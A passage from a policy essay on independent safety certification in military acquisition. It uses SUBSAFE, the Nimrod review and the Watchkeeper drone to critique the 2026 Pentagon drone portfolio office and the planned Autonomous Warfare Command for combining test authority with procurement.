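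The Navy created a certification programme called SUBSAFE that year. It covers only the parts that keep water out of the hull or let a flooding submarine recover. For each of these parts, the shipyard must hold objective evidence, such as a test record, that the part meets its specification, and an expert's opinion that it is probably sound is not enough.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes how the programme divides authority in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A programme manager controls cost and schedule but may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority finds acceptable. A separate safety and quality office audits compliance. The programme manager, who is responsible for the delivery date, therefore cannot approve a weaker joint, and the technical authority gains nothing from a faster delivery.

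Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. In 2005 the certified USS San Francisco struck an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port. Better designs and training must account for some of the improvement, but this record is better evidence than most reporting figures because it covers a long period and the losses are impossible to hide.

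Certification still depends on honest records. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines for more than 30 years, until a colleague noticed altered results in 2017. None of the submarines sank, perhaps because their designs had larger safety margins than they needed.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review and published it in 2009.

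The ministry had commissioned the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, to produce a "safety case", a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE presented the work as complete although it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. The leader of the ministry's Nimrod team was responsible for airworthiness but also under pressure to cut costs. Everyone involved tended to assume that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for more than 30 years.

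The case shows that using an outside organisation is not enough to make oversight independent, because QinetiQ was independent of the manufacturer but wanted to keep the ministry as a customer. Haddon-Cave recommended a separate regulator, which became the Military Aviation Authority. It writes the rules for British military flying, certifies aircraft, audits the people who operate them and can restrict or suspend their approvals. Named commanders, called duty holders, are personally responsible for the risk to life and must halt flying if that risk becomes unacceptable. The ministry still funds the regulator and provides many of its staff, so the regulator is less independent than a civil one.

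Fatal accidents involving British military aircraft have continued. Two Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth in 2012, killing three airmen, after years of delay in fitting a collision warning system. The fleet is smaller than it was in 2006 and flies in different places, so simply comparing deaths cannot isolate the regulator's effect.

The Army's Watchkeeper drone provides closer evidence. The regulator held it to standards much like those for crewed aircraft, and it entered service in 2014, about four years late. At least five crashed between 2014 and 2018. In one crash, the crew had overridden some of the system's protections, and the software later registered a touchdown while the drone was still in the air. Nobody died in the crashes, and investigators published their findings, but the ministry retired the type in 2025. Certification evidently did not make the drone reliable, although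 it may have kept it from flying over people.

### Why cheap drones are harder

A submarine keeps much the same hull for 30 years or more, whereas a drone's software may change every week. Frequent updates make certification harder than large numbers of drones do, because engineers can certify one software version for thousands of identical copies. With weekly updates, the harbour boat's testers get only five dusk runs for each version. Units that modify their own drones create still more versions.

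The Navy could partly solve this problem by drawing a narrow boundary, as SUBSAFE does, and certifying only the functions that keep the boat from hurting people, such as its stop command, its patrol limits and a simple radar that halts it before a collision. Contractors could then update the recognition model freely, as long as it could not override those functions. This would not help with an armed drone whose recognition model chooses what to attack, because the model would fall inside the boundary and is the part that changes most often. It would also not be worth the cost for a one-way drone that flies over a battlefield.

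Testers can also start earlier. The leading practices that GAO compared with Pentagon policy include involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. A tester who works alongside the developers for months learns the system faster but may become reluctant to delay a product that colleagues have worked hard on, so someone else should hold the veto.

### The drone portfolio office

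The office that Hegseth created in June 2026 combines duties that SUBSAFE separates. It covers drones up to Group 3, uncrewed surface vessels (which would include the harbour boat), ground robots, counter-drone systems and the software that guides them. It excludes current major programmes and the Navy's medium uncrewed ship. The Pentagon had requested $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026).

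| Power of the drone office | Check that the memo specifies |
|---|---|
| Approves a programme's move to its next stage | The secretary or deputy may give the decision to someone else |
| Directs changes to drone budgets | The deputy settles disputes |
| Sets safety certification standards | Coordination with the policy under secretary on changes to autonomy policy |
| Oversees operational tests and decides when a drone is ready for mass production | Quarterly updates to the deputy on test outcomes |
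| Halts the fielding of any system | Only what the law allows |
| Decides what information is secret | Consultation with the intelligence under secretary |

Three of these six checks lead to the deputy secretary, to whom the office reports. The memo gives no role to the director of operational test or to an inspector general. Both keep their statutory powers, which a memo cannot repeal, and the test director may still review any operational test. But the memo excludes current major programmes, so the office is left mostly with systems whose production the test director cannot hold up without first designating them as major. The office may also contribute to the appraisals of staff lent to it by other organisations. If those staff include testers, people who want the drones will help to appraise the people testing them.

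Supporters argue that divided authority was itself dangerous. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), about a parallel office for the Navy's robotic systems, says that years of fragmented practice dispersed accountability and slowed delivery. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again* reports that William Toti, the official who oversees the Navy's office, promised "clear accountability, faster decisions". The argument is strong for autonomous systems. An anonymous source blamed the boat accidents off California in 2025 partly on poor communication between one company's boat and another's software, and a single office could require both companies to fix it. It could also ground every boat running a faulty recognition model on the same day, which no other body could easily do.

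Hegseth has defended faster buying on similar grounds, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." An imperfect drone now may be safer for soldiers than a tested one next year if they are dying for lack of drones.

That case supports having a single office buy drones and make them work together, but not letting that office control the tests. The Navy could keep one executive in charge of money and schedule and leave the technical veto with someone else, as it does for submarines. Its current reforms will instead give portfolio executives direct authority over technical functions as well as programme offices, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Reshapes Warfighting Acquisition System*. Repeated reorganisation also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. The Navy replaced the head of its robotic systems portfolio after eight months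 and gave the work to an executive who already managed surface warships.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Vincent reports that Hegseth wants the planned command to have "service-like authorities" and to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". An operator's complaint about the buoy would then reach the engineers without leaving the organisation, and could lead to a repair in days. But the same commander would be responsible for the patrols, the purchases and possibly the tests, and so would have several reasons to call the fault a known issue.

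US Special Operations Command has bought much of its own equipment since the late 1980s, so a command that both buys and uses equipment is not new. But special operations forces are relatively small and highly trained, while the new command is supposed to spread autonomous systems across all the services.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page plan dated 30 November. The Pentagon is to confer with Congress on the command's buying powers by 31 December 2026 and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent mentions no independent tester or safety authority, though a one-page list of deadlines may omit them. Congress could require one as a condition of the new powers. But according to the plan, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress passes no law, which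 reduces what lawmakers can demand in return.
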